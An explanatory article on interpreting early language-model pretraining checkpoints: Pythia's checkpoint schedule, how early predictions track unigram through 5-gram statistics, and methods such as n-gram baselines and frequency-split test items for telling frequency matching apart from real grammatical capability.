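# Pitfalls of drawing conclusions from early pretraining checkpoints

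## What are pretraining checkpoints, and what do the earliest ones produce?

A pretraining checkpoint is a copy of a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, saved during training. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a large corpus before any later tuning turns it into an assistant. One run can produce hundreds of checkpoints. Researchers can give each one the same test to trace when grammar, factual recall or arithmetic appears, and several groups publish sets of checkpoints (checkpoint suites) for that purpose. The earliest checkpoints behave very differently from the finished model. Much of what they write follows from how often words and short phrases occur in the training text, so a test built for finished models can measure something else when run on them.

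### Prediction, loss and steps

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Training consists of comparing those probabilities with the token that really came next. The usual measure of the error on a single token is its surprisal:

$$S(w_i) = -\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

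A token has a surprisal of 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and about 10 bits if the model gave it a probability of 1/1,000. The loss, which training reduces, is the average surprisal over many tokens, usually calculated with the natural logarithm instead of base two. This changes only the unit (1 bit is about 0.69 natural units), so *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) treats surprisal as the loss in base two.

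Their models choose among roughly 50,000 tokens. Before training, they spread probability more or less evenly across all of them, so the loss is about $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits per token. A good part of the drop from there requires no grammar or knowledge of the world, only learning which tokens are common, such as "the", and which are rare, such as "liqueur".

At each training step, the program computes the loss on a batch of text and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered that loss. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. The number of tokens a model has processed is the number of steps times the number of tokens per batch. Batch sizes vary a lot between projects, so two models at step 1,000 may have processed very different amounts of text.

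### N-gram models

The natural yardstick for a model that has learned only word and phrase frequencies is the n-gram model, which people built long before neural networks took over. An n-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive tokens (a unigram is one, a bigram two). An n-gram model predicts the next token from the previous *n* − 1 and ignores everything earlier. Its probabilities are ratios of counts $C$ in a corpus:

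$$P(w_i \mid w_{i-n+1}, \dots, w_{i-1}) = \frac{C(w_{i-n+1}, \dots, w_{i-1}, w_i)}{C(w_{i-n+1}, \dots, w_{i-1})}$$

For a unigram there is no context, so the probability is just the token's count divided by the length of the corpus.

In the ten-word corpus *the dog saw the cat and the dog ran home*, "the" occurs three times, and "dog" follows it twice. The bigram probability of "dog" after "the" is therefore 2/3, a surprisal of about 0.58 bits. A unigram model uses only the overall frequency of "dog", two words in ten, so it gives a probability of 1/5, or about 2.3 bits. One word of context thus lowers the surprisal by about 1.7 bits.

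The pair "cat ran" never occurs in the corpus, so the formula gives "ran" a probability of zero after "cat" and an infinite surprisal, even though the phrase is ordinary. The standard fix is backoff, in which the model uses the next shorter sequence when the longer one has no count. Here, it uses the unigram probability of "ran", which is 1/10. In the full version, which Slava Katz published in 1987 and which Chang and colleagues cite for their own n-gram models, the model also slightly lowers the probabilities of sequences that do occur and scales the fallback probabilities so that everything sums to one. Backoff matters more as *n* grows, because most five-token sequences in new text are absent from any corpus.

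Counting more text cannot fix a bigram model's short window. In "The keys to the cabinet …" the right continuation is "are", because the subject is "keys". A bigram model predicts the next word from "cabinet" alone, and after "cabinet" the singular "is" will normally be more common.

### Why developers save checkpoints, and the Pythia suite

Developers save checkpoints first of all so that they can recover when a machine fails or a training run goes wrong. Sometimes the loss suddenly climbs instead of falling. When this happened with the multilingual model BLOOM, its developers went back to an earlier checkpoint and skipped the text that had triggered the problem. Checkpoints also help developers find out why this happens. In *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, Merrill (2024), at the research institute Ai2, examined checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter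 model and found that its parameters shrank on average over training while a few outliers grew far larger than the rest. This combination may explain the instability Ai2 had run into.

Researchers publish checkpoints for a different reason, which is to make training easier to study. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) set out to study how models develop over training and how that development changes with size. They found no suitable public set of models. Some had secret training data, some came with only one or two checkpoints, and some used different text for different sizes. So the group, most of it at the research organisation EleutherAI, trained its own models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It trained them all on the same text in the same order. The text is the Pile, a public collection of mostly English documents, and a second copy of the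 suite uses a version without near-duplicates. The suite has since grown to ten sizes, starting at 14 million parameters.

Researchers can also use published checkpoints to run experiments on training itself. Biderman and colleagues took checkpoints of four of their models from 21 billion tokens before the end of training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and finished training. The models then chose the stereotyped pronoun less often on a test of occupational bias. Everything else about the run was the same, so the altered pronouns must account for the difference.

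Pythia remains the suite on which much of the research on early training rests, so its schedule is worth having in detail. Each step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, at every model size. A full run takes 143,000 steps, which comes to about 300 billion tokens. For each model there are 154 checkpoints:

- one at step 0, before any training
- ten at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling up to 512
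- 143 at every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000

Biderman and colleagues added the ten doubling steps later, when they retrained the whole suite. They also used the same batch size for all model sizes, three of which had previously used batches twice as large. Without that change, the same step number would have corresponded to different amounts of text at different model sizes.

Even so, there are few checkpoints from the period when the model changes fastest. There are none between steps 512 and 1,000 or between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the model trains on more than 2 billion tokens in the second gap.

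The learning rate is also still changing over this stretch. Most projects begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak, since large updates tend to destabilise a randomly initialised network. In the configuration that Biderman and colleagues published for Pythia, the warm-up takes up the first 1% of the run, or 1,430 steps, and the rate then declines slowly along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. Every Pythia checkpoint up to and including step 1,000 therefore comes from the warm-up. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same warm-up length as the baseline for small models trained on Pythia's data. Pythia's peak learning rate also varies with model size. It is about eight times higher for the 70-million-parameter model than for the 12-billion one, so by step 512 the smaller model has processed the same text as the larger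 one but taken much larger updates.

Other suites fill some of the gaps. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds 45 training runs at five sizes up to 410 million parameters, with different random starting points and data orders. About 7,000 checkpoints from these runs are public, so researchers can check whether a finding from one run holds in the others. Ai2's OLMo models have public checkpoints at larger sizes and use a different training recipe. For *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) retrained one Pythia model and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps between steps 100 and 3,000, because the original checkpoints were too far apart for the early change they were studying.

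### What the earliest checkpoints write

The simplest way to see what an early checkpoint has learned is to have it generate text. Chang and colleagues trained five models of 124 million parameters, each from a different random start, saved 222 checkpoints per run and had the checkpoints complete 100 snippets of unseen text. In one of their illustrations, the step 0 checkpoint continues the prompt "This is" with unrelated tokens, including "liqueur", "Jakarta" and "jalapeno".

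By step 100 the jumble has gone. Across the completions, 99.8% of output tokens are "the", a comma or a period, and nearly all the rest are words like "to", "of" or "and". By step 1,000 the model produces phrases, but with very little variety. "Of the first" appears in 86.5% of completions, and at least twice in 71.1%. By step 10,000 the model produces coherent sentences, completing the prompt with "a great way to make a difference in your life". At that step 10.8% of completions still repeat some three-word phrase at least three times, and at the end of training 4.7% do.

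A predictor that remembers only one word would be expected to loop. In the ten-word corpus above, "dog" is the most likely word after "the", "saw" is tied for most likely after "dog", and "the" always follows "saw". Always choosing the most likely next word can therefore produce *the dog saw the dog saw the dog* without end. "Of the first of the" repeats in a similar way, because each word commonly follows the one before it. Chang and colleagues also found a statistical resemblance to simple predictors. As training progressed, their models' surprisals correlated most strongly first with those of a unigram model and then with those of a bigram model.

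The samples exaggerate the effect somewhat. Chang and colleagues generated them at a temperature of 0.3, which sharpens the model's probabilities. If one token is twice as likely as another, sampling at 0.3 makes it about ten times as likely. A model that gives "the" a modestly higher probability than other tokens will therefore print it far more often than that probability implies, so the 99.8% figure is not the probability that the model assigns to those three tokens.

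The step numbers need even more care, because these runs used batches of 256 sequences of 128 tokens. That is 32,768 tokens a step, 1/64 as many as in Pythia's runs.

| Step in Chang and colleagues | Tokens processed | Pythia step with as many tokens | Typical completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | random tokens |
| 100 | 3.3 million | between 1 and 2 | "the", commas, periods |
| 1,000 | 33 million | about 16 | loops of short, frequent phrases |
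| 10,000 | 330 million | about 160 | coherent sentences, some repetition |
| 100,000 | 3.3 billion | about 1,600 | sentences that fit the prompt more closely |
| 1,000,000 | 33 billion | about 16,000 | several coherent sentences in a row |

The third column converts tokens only. A Pythia model is unlikely to write coherent sentences at step 160, because by then it has had only 160 updates, all early in the warm-up, while the other model has had 10,000. Progress early in training depends on the number and size of the updates as well as the amount of text, so neither step counts nor token counts are directly comparable across projects. Even the model that Dahiya and Blondin retrained with the same architecture and batch size as the Pythia original differs from it in loss by 0.287 at step 1,000. From step 2,000 onwards, the difference never exceeds 0.056.

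### From early measurements to claims about the model

Anyone who read a page of "of the first" repeated over and over could tell that it didn't come from a finished model. But researchers seldom read pages of output. They compute a score, which doesn't show how the model got it. Chang and colleagues point out that a model can reach the same surprisal on a token by predicting it from its overall frequency or from the context.

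They also found a case where the measurements suggest learning that never took place. They dated the learning of each token in their test set to the point when its surprisal had fallen halfway from chance to the lowest value it would ever reach. Of the 122 tokens in both the least predictable 1% by 5-gram probability and the earliest 1% by date, 96% never improved on chance surprisal by more than 5%. The lowest surprisal for these tokens was a small dip during the first steps, so a tiny drop was enough to reach the halfway point.

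The error can also run in the opposite direction. He and colleagues gave "The keys to the cabinet" to the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model at step 1,000, and the model scored "is" above "are". When they converted the same internal state into word scores with the finished model's output layer, "are" scored higher. The early checkpoint's failure therefore comes at least in part from its undertrained output layer.

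He and colleagues note that studies of how models develop usually date an ability by when the right token starts to appear in the output. Other studies look for structure inside an early checkpoint, or compare two models' early scores to decide which is likely to turn out better. All of them depend on the inference that a score or structure found early in training shows what the model can do at that point, or what it will become.

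## How closely do early predictions follow n-gram statistics, and when does that end?

Early in training, the probability a language model assigns to a word depends mostly on how common the word is. The match is closest within the first few hundred steps of a Pythia run, then weakens but doesn't disappear. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) measured this relationship in 1,418 model checkpoints in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*.

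### The models and the test words

The set covers all ten Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and the extra PolyPythias runs. Michaelov and colleagues added eight GPT-2 runs from another project, which had trained this older OpenAI design at two sizes on OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages. All of these models are transformers, the standard architecture, in which attention heads move information from earlier words to the current position.

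To find out whether the architecture matters, they also trained six transformers, six Mamba models and six RWKV models, each with 130 to 169 million parameters. Mamba and RWKV have no attention heads and instead carry a running state forward from word to word. All three architectures processed the same OpenWebText sequences at the same steps, for a total of 4,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens).

Michaelov and colleagues tested the models on ordinary prose, using sentences from FineWeb, another web corpus, that did not occur in the models' training data. They picked one word per sentence, the fifth or later, and kept it only if it was a single token for every model. The main analysis uses 77,999 such words. For each word, they recorded the log-probability from every checkpoint and calculated n-gram log-probabilities for *n* from 1 to 5, using counts from the corpus on which that model was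 trained. They used a simplified backoff that multiplies the score by 0.4 for each word dropped from the context. The resulting scores do not quite sum to one, but this matters little for a correlation.

### One peak after another

The correlation between a model's predictions and unigram log-probability rises first, peaks and then falls. The correlation with bigrams peaks next, followed by each longer n-gram in turn, up to 5-grams. Chang and colleagues had found the same order in their five runs. Michaelov and colleagues found it at every model size, on both training corpora and in all three architectures. They also separated two changes that happen together: predictions become more similar to longer n-grams and less similar to shorter ones. The drop in similarity to shorter n-grams is greater in larger models.

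*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) finds that Pythia's correlations with bigrams and trigrams peak at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. After that, they decline, as does the correlation with unigrams.

Michaelov and colleagues also measured how similar in meaning each word is to the words before it, which can capture a link between "pilot" and "airplane" even when they are far apart in a sentence. They represented words as fastText vectors and took the cosine similarity between each word's vector and the average vector of its context. The results depended on which vectors they used. The correlation between similarity and the model's predictions peaked together with the unigram correlation when the vectors were trained on a large web crawl, and at about the same time as the trigram correlation when they were trained on Wikipedia.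 The web-crawl measure correlates with word frequency at 0.67 to 0.69, compared with 0.34 to 0.35 for the Wikipedia measure, so much of its apparent effect could be due to word frequency.

### Three predictors in one regression

To pull these influences apart, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a linear regression at every checkpoint:

$$\log P_{\text{model}}(w) \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log P_{\text{unigram}}(w) + \beta_5 \log P_{\text{5-gram}}(w) + \beta_s \, \text{similarity}(w)$$

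They put all variables on a common scale. Each coefficient then gives the change in the model's log-probability, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by a standard deviation and the other two stay fixed. The coefficients go through three phases:

1. The unigram coefficient climbs from about zero to its peak, and the similarity coefficient rises too. The 5-gram coefficient does not rise at all and even dips slightly below zero.
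2. The unigram coefficient falls while the 5-gram coefficient rises sharply.
3. Both change more and more slowly and begin to level off.

In the first phase, the preceding four words add nothing to what frequency already predicts, but similarity does add something. Once the regression accounts for both n-gram terms, the similarity effect appears early and lasts for the rest of training, with much the same result for both sets of word vectors. Some early predictions therefore fit the topic of a sentence in a way that word frequency and 5-grams do not capture. This does not show that the models compute anything like similarity, and Michaelov and colleagues note that there is no direct evidence that it plays a causal role.

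At the unigram peak, the three predictors together account for 86% to 98% of the variance in log-probability ($R^2$), depending on the model. The fit then drops and stabilises in models with fewer than about half a billion parameters, and declines most in the largest models. $R^2$ is below 0.5 only in the first steps, before the unigram pattern appears (up to step 32 in most models and step 128 in the smallest Pythia). Neither counting n-grams in the other training corpus nor testing the regression on 39,474 fresh words changes these results much.

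### Reading the fit

An $R^2$ of 0.98 means that word frequencies, 5-gram counts and word vectors together can predict nearly all of the variation in the log-probabilities that such a checkpoint gives to different words.

The later value of 0.5 is easier to misread. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71 between the regression's output and the model's, and it does not mean that half of the model's computation is n-gram lookup. Common words are more likely to come next, so even a perfect predictor's output would correlate with word frequency, which explains part of the remaining fit.

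Michaelov and colleagues find that unigram probability still has an effect when 5-gram probability is already in the regression, and they conclude that the models over-predict common words. This evidence is suggestive at best, because 5-gram counts are sparse. When a five-word sequence occurs only once or twice in the corpus, its count is a poor guide to the next word, so a good predictor should also use overall word frequency. Some of the unigram effect may therefore come from poor 5-gram estimates.

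The drop in the fit to n-gram statistics is more informative than its final level. The fit drops most for the largest Pythia models, which already outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks during the same phase. Michaelov and colleagues infer that the large models' predictions reflect more complex cues by then.

### Text with no structure beyond n-grams

Natural text is an imperfect test of how closely a model follows n-gram statistics, because n-gram predictors and better predictors both do well on it. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) therefore generated artificial text. They counted unigrams and bigrams in the Pile, sampled sequences of 2,049 tokens from the n-gram models, and measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on them. Text from the bigram model has realistic word pairs but no sentences or topic. A checkpoint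 that predicts from pairs alone should do well on this text, while one that has started to rely on longer context should do worse because that context is misleading.

The loss on unigram and bigram text drops to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rises until about step 1,024 and then falls again. The low point comes earlier for unigram text. On text from a 3-gram model, the loss only levels off for a while at the corresponding point. The models' loss on real text falls throughout. The rise on unigram and bigram text is hard to explain unless the models had been relying on short-range statistics and then came to rely on them less.

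Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, meaning that the model learns a sequence's statistics from the sequence itself. If so, the loss should be lower near the end of a sequence than near its beginning. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, this happens to some extent by step 1,000 on unigram text, and after step 8,000 on bigram text. They call this evidence correlational. If they are right, the low loss at step 128 and the same low loss at step 100,000 have different causes.

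They also compared predictions directly, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions *P* and *Q* over the next token, it is

$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log_2 \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

and it equals zero only when the two are identical. This is a stricter test than correlation. Suppose an n-gram model gives three words the probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, while a language model gives them 16/21, 4/21 and 1/21. The log-probabilities lie on a straight line, so the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the language model gives the commonest word 76% instead of 57%. The divergence is about 0.16 bits. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, make the same objection to correlations: two unigram models that differ only in temperature have almost perfectly correlated surprisals.

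The stricter test gives the same result. The divergence of Pythia's predictions from those of unigram and bigram models first shrinks and then grows. Michaelov and colleagues note that this agrees with their own finding that larger models move further away from them.

### When the match fades

For Pythia, these studies give a fairly consistent timetable.

| Pythia step | Tokens processed | Relation to n-gram statistics | Source |
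|---|---|---|---|
| up to 16 | 34 million | predictions are close to uniform | Fehlauer and colleagues |
| 16 to 256 | 34 to 537 million | predictions move to the unigram distribution | Fehlauer and colleagues |
| 64 to 256 | 134 to 537 million | first low point of the loss on unigram and bigram text | Belrose and colleagues |
| 256 to 2,000 | 0.5 to 4.2 billion | predictions leave the unigram distribution as context comes into use | Fehlauer and colleagues |
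| about 1,000 | 2.1 billion | correlations with bigrams and trigrams peak | Michaelov and Levy |

These boundaries are gradual, so there is no single step at which a model stops resembling an n-gram model. The timetable also applies only to Pythia. The models that Michaelov and colleagues studied on OpenWebText generally reached each phase in fewer steps than Pythia, even though they processed about half a million tokens per step, a quarter of Pythia's number. If the amount of text determined the timing, they would have needed about four times as many steps. The runs of Chang and colleagues took more steps than Pythia, but less text, to come closest to the unigram distribution. They did so around step 1,000, after 33 million tokens, while Pythia does so at about step 256, after 537 million.

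The number of tokens does not explain the timing of the n-gram phase any better than the number of steps does. Batch size, learning rate and training text all vary between these projects, and nobody has varied them one at a time to see which determines the timing. The learning-rate warm-up is an obvious possible cause, and Fehlauer and colleagues warn that it may distort what they observed. Belrose and colleagues retrained the 14-million-parameter and 70-million-parameter Pythia models with a warm-up of 14,300 steps, ten times the usual length, and found no consistent effect on the overall shape of the loss curves. The warm-up is therefore unlikely to create the phases, though it could still change when they occur. Anyone who needs to know whether a particular checkpoint is in the n-gram phase should measure its correlation with n-grams directly.

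Model size also affects the timing, but not in a consistent direction. Larger Pythia models generally go through the phases earlier, but Michaelov and colleagues found the reverse in the two GPT-2 sizes. Size has a clearer effect on the end state, where smaller models have a larger unigram coefficient and a smaller 5-gram coefficient. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to make much use of longer contexts.

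*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports a result that seems to contradict this. On a sentence-completion task, the rank correlation between Pythia's predictions and 5-gram scores was 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. But 5-gram scores partly reflect word frequency, and a simple correlation, unlike the regression, doesn't remove that overlap. The 5-gram scores also came from Wikipedia rather than the models' training text. The two results are compatible if larger models depend less on word frequency and more on the specific preceding words.

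### Why short sequences come first

Belrose and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the order. If $x$ is an input and $\mu$ the average input, the average loss can take the form of a Taylor series:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(x)] = \sum_{\alpha} \frac{\partial^{\alpha}\mathcal{L}(\mu)}{\alpha!}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)^{\alpha}\big]$$

Each term multiplies a derivative of the loss by a moment of the data. The lowest moments are averages, the next ones describe how pairs of input values vary together, and higher ones describe larger groups. The factorial $\alpha!$ in the denominator shrinks the high-order terms, so the low-order terms should dominate at the start of training. The high-order terms can grow large enough to matter only as the network adapts to the data.

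A theorem links the moments of encoded text to the frequencies of word combinations. Suppose a text is encoded as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each pairing of a position and a vocabulary item. The average of the product of two entries, say "the first word is *pear*" and "the third word is *apple*", is the probability that both hold. Every moment is likewise the frequency of some combination of words, which need not be adjacent, and low-order moments correspond to combinations of few words.

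The theorem does not prove that networks must learn in this order. That also requires assuming that the derivatives behave well, and Belrose and colleagues present this step as motivation for their experiments. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) raise the simpler possibility that networks may just learn the most frequent patterns, which tend to be the simple ones in natural data. A long legal notice that appears on millions of web pages could help decide between the two explanations, because it is a very frequent but high-order pattern. Networks should learn it early if frequency determines when they learn a pattern, and late if n-gram order does.

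### What remains in the finished model

A falling correlation could mean that training erases the n-gram statistics or that it builds other things on top of them. To investigate, Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for a small set of parameters that would produce bigram predictions with the other parameters set to zero. They always kept the embeddings, which translate between tokens and the model's internal vectors. The search left the parameter values unchanged and only chose which ones to keep, rewarding agreement with the true bigram distribution and penalising the number kept.

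Fully trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to about 1 billion parameters contain subnetworks whose predictions closely follow bigram statistics. At every model size, about 10 million parameters were enough to reach nearly the best possible match, and the best subnetworks' surprisals correlated with bigram surprisal at more than 0.95. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the non-embedding parameters had a correlation of 0.959, compared with 0.632 for the complete model.

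The subnetworks in that model reproduce bigrams best at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the complete model's predictions were most bigram-like. The model evidently kept refining its bigram statistics while they were becoming less visible in its output. The statistics later became slightly harder to extract, with the correlation for a subnetwork of half a million parameters falling from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at the end of training.

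The search also finds subnetworks in untrained models. Their correlations are lower, but they can become high if the researchers insert a trained model's embeddings. So a search this flexible can partly construct the bigram predictor it is supposed to detect. Chang and Bergen's removal test is better evidence. Deleting the bigram subnetwork from a finished model raised its loss drastically, and the model repeated a single frequent token. Deleting a random set of parameters of the same size from the same layers had almost no effect. The complete model clearly depends on the subnetwork's parameters, although the test doesn't show whether bigram prediction is all they do.

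Unigram statistics also persist, and in much newer models. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) finds that fully trained Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models all encode overall word frequencies along a single direction in their internal space. In Pythia, that direction is absent at the start of training and forms within the first few thousand steps.

### What the correlations leave open

A high correlation with bigram probability does not show how a model makes its predictions. The model could store word pairs individually, or it could learn which classes of words follow which, and both would produce similar correlations. The removal test above provides stronger evidence about the mechanism because it measures the effect of changing the model. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that the strongest evidence on how data statistics shape a model would come from controlled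 changes to the training data, and adds that researchers seldom make them at realistic scale because of the cost.

A further difficulty is that n-gram probabilities of different orders overlap. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) writes the bigram log-probability as a sum:

$$\log P(w_i \mid w_{i-1}) = \log P(w_i) + \text{PMI}(w_i; w_{i-1})$$

The first term is the unigram log-probability. The second, pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much more often the two words occur together than their separate frequencies would predict. In the ten-word corpus about the dog and the cat, the PMI of "the" and "dog" is the 1.7 bits that one word of context saved. If a model has learned the first term, its predictions will correlate with the sum, even if it has learned nothing about pairs. When researchers try to read these quantities from a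 model's internal activations, they recover unigram log-probability best and PMI much less well.

The same goes for longer sequences. In the data of Chang and colleagues, token frequency and 5-gram probability correlate at 0.632 on a log scale. A checkpoint that predicted purely from token frequency would therefore correlate at 0.632 with a 5-gram model without using any context, so the order of the peaks and the regression coefficients are more informative than the height of any one curve.

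Early models can also resemble people because both depend on frequency. Earlier work had found that Pythia's surprisals fit human reading times best at around step 1,000 and worse from then on. Michaelov and Levy propose that this is because reading times themselves follow short n-grams, a simpler explanation than the early model processing language in a more human way. They used eye-tracking records of 470 people reading 55 short passages. Among the n-gram models, unigrams and bigrams fitted the reading times best, and in almost all cases Pythia fitted them best when it was most n-gram-like.

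### Why separate runs agree

Researchers often treat agreement across training runs as a sign that a finding is real. Runs agree closely even early in training. In the study by Chang and colleagues, the surprisals of any two runs correlate at more than 0.95 after step 1,000. The runs are most alike almost exactly when their predictions match the unigram distribution. Their similarity then declines slowly until the models approach the 5-gram distribution, and increases again for the rest of training.

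Michaelov and colleagues found nearly the same agreement between different architectures. At every step they tested from step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of their transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models correlate at 0.93 or more. The three kinds of model share their training text but not transformer attention heads, which Mamba and RWKV lack. Two n-gram models counted from different halves of the Pile would also agree closely, though both would contain only counts.

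Fehlauer and colleagues compared five runs at each model size, using Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, and measured the divergence between the runs' full predictions. Between steps 16 and 256, the runs grow sharply more similar as they move toward the unigram distribution. Their agreement hardly varies between contexts in this period, as expected if the models are ignoring context. Between steps 256 and 2,000, when the models start using context, the runs move sharply apart, although the loss of every run keeps falling. After step 2,000, runs of the larger models slowly grow more alike again, while runs of the smallest end up about as far apart as they began. The runs do converge on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but on rare words the finished models disagree more than they did before any training.

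Benchmark answers follow a similar course. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of different PolyPythias runs on two sets of science questions, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between runs peaks at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and drops to about 0.5 by step 10,000. At step 1,000, a run agrees more with other runs than with its own final answers, for which kappa is only about 0.5.

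Van der Wal and colleagues note that accuracy begins to improve around the same step and that other studies place the formation of several circuits there. They conclude that core semantic functions emerge at a consistent stage of training. They may be right, but the peak in agreement between runs is weak evidence. The peak falls at about the step where Pythia's predictions correlate most strongly with bigrams and trigrams, and runs that choose answers by the frequency of short phrases would make the same choices, including the same mistakes. Agreement also drops afterwards while accuracy rises, which should not happen if the agreement came from abilities that the models keep and improve.

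Repeating an early result on ten random seeds rules out an accident of one run, but word frequency could still be the cause, because all ten runs learn nearly the same frequencies. To rule out frequency, researchers need to know how an n-gram model would score on the same test items.

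## How can frequency matching be told apart from real capability?

An early checkpoint that scores 66% on a two-choice grammar test may have partly learned the rule, or it may just give higher probability to whichever answer is more common. The behaviour is frequency matching if counts of words or short sequences in the training data are enough to reproduce it. A model with a real capability would still succeed when frequency cues are gone or point to the wrong answer. Researchers can separate the two by changing the test items or how they add up the results. Each change removes only some cues, so a convincing case usually needs more than one.

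### Score an n-gram model on the same items

An n-gram model's score on a test is the frequency baseline, and it can be far from chance. The best-known grammar test is *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019). It consists of minimal pairs, each made up of two nearly identical sentences, only one of them acceptable, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so chance is 50%. Linguists wrote templates for 67 grammatical phenomena, and a program filled them with words to produce 1,000 pairs for each.

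A 5-gram model with counts from 3.1 billion tokens of news text scored 61.2% on BLiMP. GPT-2 with 774 million parameters scored 81.5%, and individual human judges scored 88.6%. A checkpoint that scores 60% is therefore ten points above chance but no better than a model that only counts word sequences. The 5-gram model's score also varies by type of grammar, from 36.9% on ellipsis to 79.5% on irregular verb forms, where it slightly outscored Transformer-XL, a neural model.

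Even a unigram model can look competent on some grammatical phenomena. In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) found that a unigram model got every sentence pair right on 7 of the 67 phenomena and 98.1% right on another, but every pair wrong on 8. When two sentences differ in a single word, a unigram model picks the one with the more common word, so its score depends only on how often the template used to build the pairs makes that word the right one.

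Two models with the same score need not succeed on the same items. Choshen and colleagues recorded each model's accuracy on all 67 phenomena and correlated these profiles. The profiles of two sizes of GPT-2 correlated at more than 0.9 when their average accuracies were closest. A 5-gram model with the same average accuracy as a small GPT-2 did not have a similar profile. Two 5-gram models counted from different corpora also correlated differently with the same network. A good baseline therefore uses the model's own training text, and the comparison should be item by item.

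Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMPPI*, made such a comparison with 12,866 pairs in 33 languages. The pairs involve words like "anymore", which normally need a negation or a similar expression nearby. Twelve finished multilingual models averaged 94.5% on the pairs that a 5-gram model solves and 87.7% on the others. Within one model family, the gap was 13.1 points at 1 billion parameters and 2.8 points at 27 billion. Güven and colleagues found no better predictor of where models make mistakes than the 5-gram model's results, and they want n-gram baselines to become standard. But both the 5-gram model and the neural models do worse when the negation is further away, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the neural models rely on 5-grams.

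### Match the frequency of the answers

A more direct approach is to choose right and wrong answers that are about equally common. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) does this for verb meanings. It replaces the verb in a real sentence with other verbs from the same narrow frequency range and tracks how often models score the original sentence higher as training proceeds. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) sorts nouns and verbs into ten frequency ranges, using counts from each model's own training corpus. A word that is common in speech to children can be rare in Wikipedia, so a single word list would favour one of the models.

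Matching answers by word frequency removes only the unigram cue. Even if "eat" and "drive" were equally common, a bigram model would solve the pair because "eat breakfast" is far more common than "drive breakfast". Researchers therefore still need an n-gram baseline on the matched items. Matching isn't possible for many grammar tests because the answers are fixed words, such as "is" and "are", that researchers can't swap for equally common ones.

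### Separate the items by which answer is more common

When researchers can't match the answer options for frequency, they can split the items into those where frequency favours the right answer and those where it favours the wrong one. This can change the result considerably. Suppose a test has 100 pairs, and the correct word is the more common one in 65 of them.

| | Correct answers where the right word is commoner (65 pairs) | Correct answers where the right word is rarer (35 pairs) | Overall accuracy | Accuracy with both groups weighted equally |
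|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the commoner word | 65 | 0 | 65% | 50% |
| Early model | 62 | 4 | 66% | 53% |
| Later model | 60 | 28 | 88% | 86% |

The early model's accuracy of 66% looks well above chance, but the model chooses the more common word in 93 of the 100 pairs. Its accuracy is 95% on the 65 pairs where the more common word is correct and 11% on the 35 pairs where it is wrong. Weighting the two groups equally gives 53%. The later model does slightly worse on the first group, and its whole improvement comes from the second.

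The overall score also depends on the mix of items. Suppose the more common word were correct in 80 pairs instead of 65, and each model kept the same accuracy in each group. The early model would then score about 79% and the later model about 90%, so the gap would shrink from 22 points to 11.

Real models can show a split like this even after training. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, tested finished versions of BERT, a model that fills in a missing word from the words on both sides. BERT had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb in grammatical but nonsensical sentences. Its overall error rate was 16.8%, but the rate was 2.2% when the right form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common.

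Splitting test items by overall word frequency may not be enough, because the word that is rarer overall can still be more likely after the preceding word. Researchers may need to split the items again by bigram or 5-gram probability.

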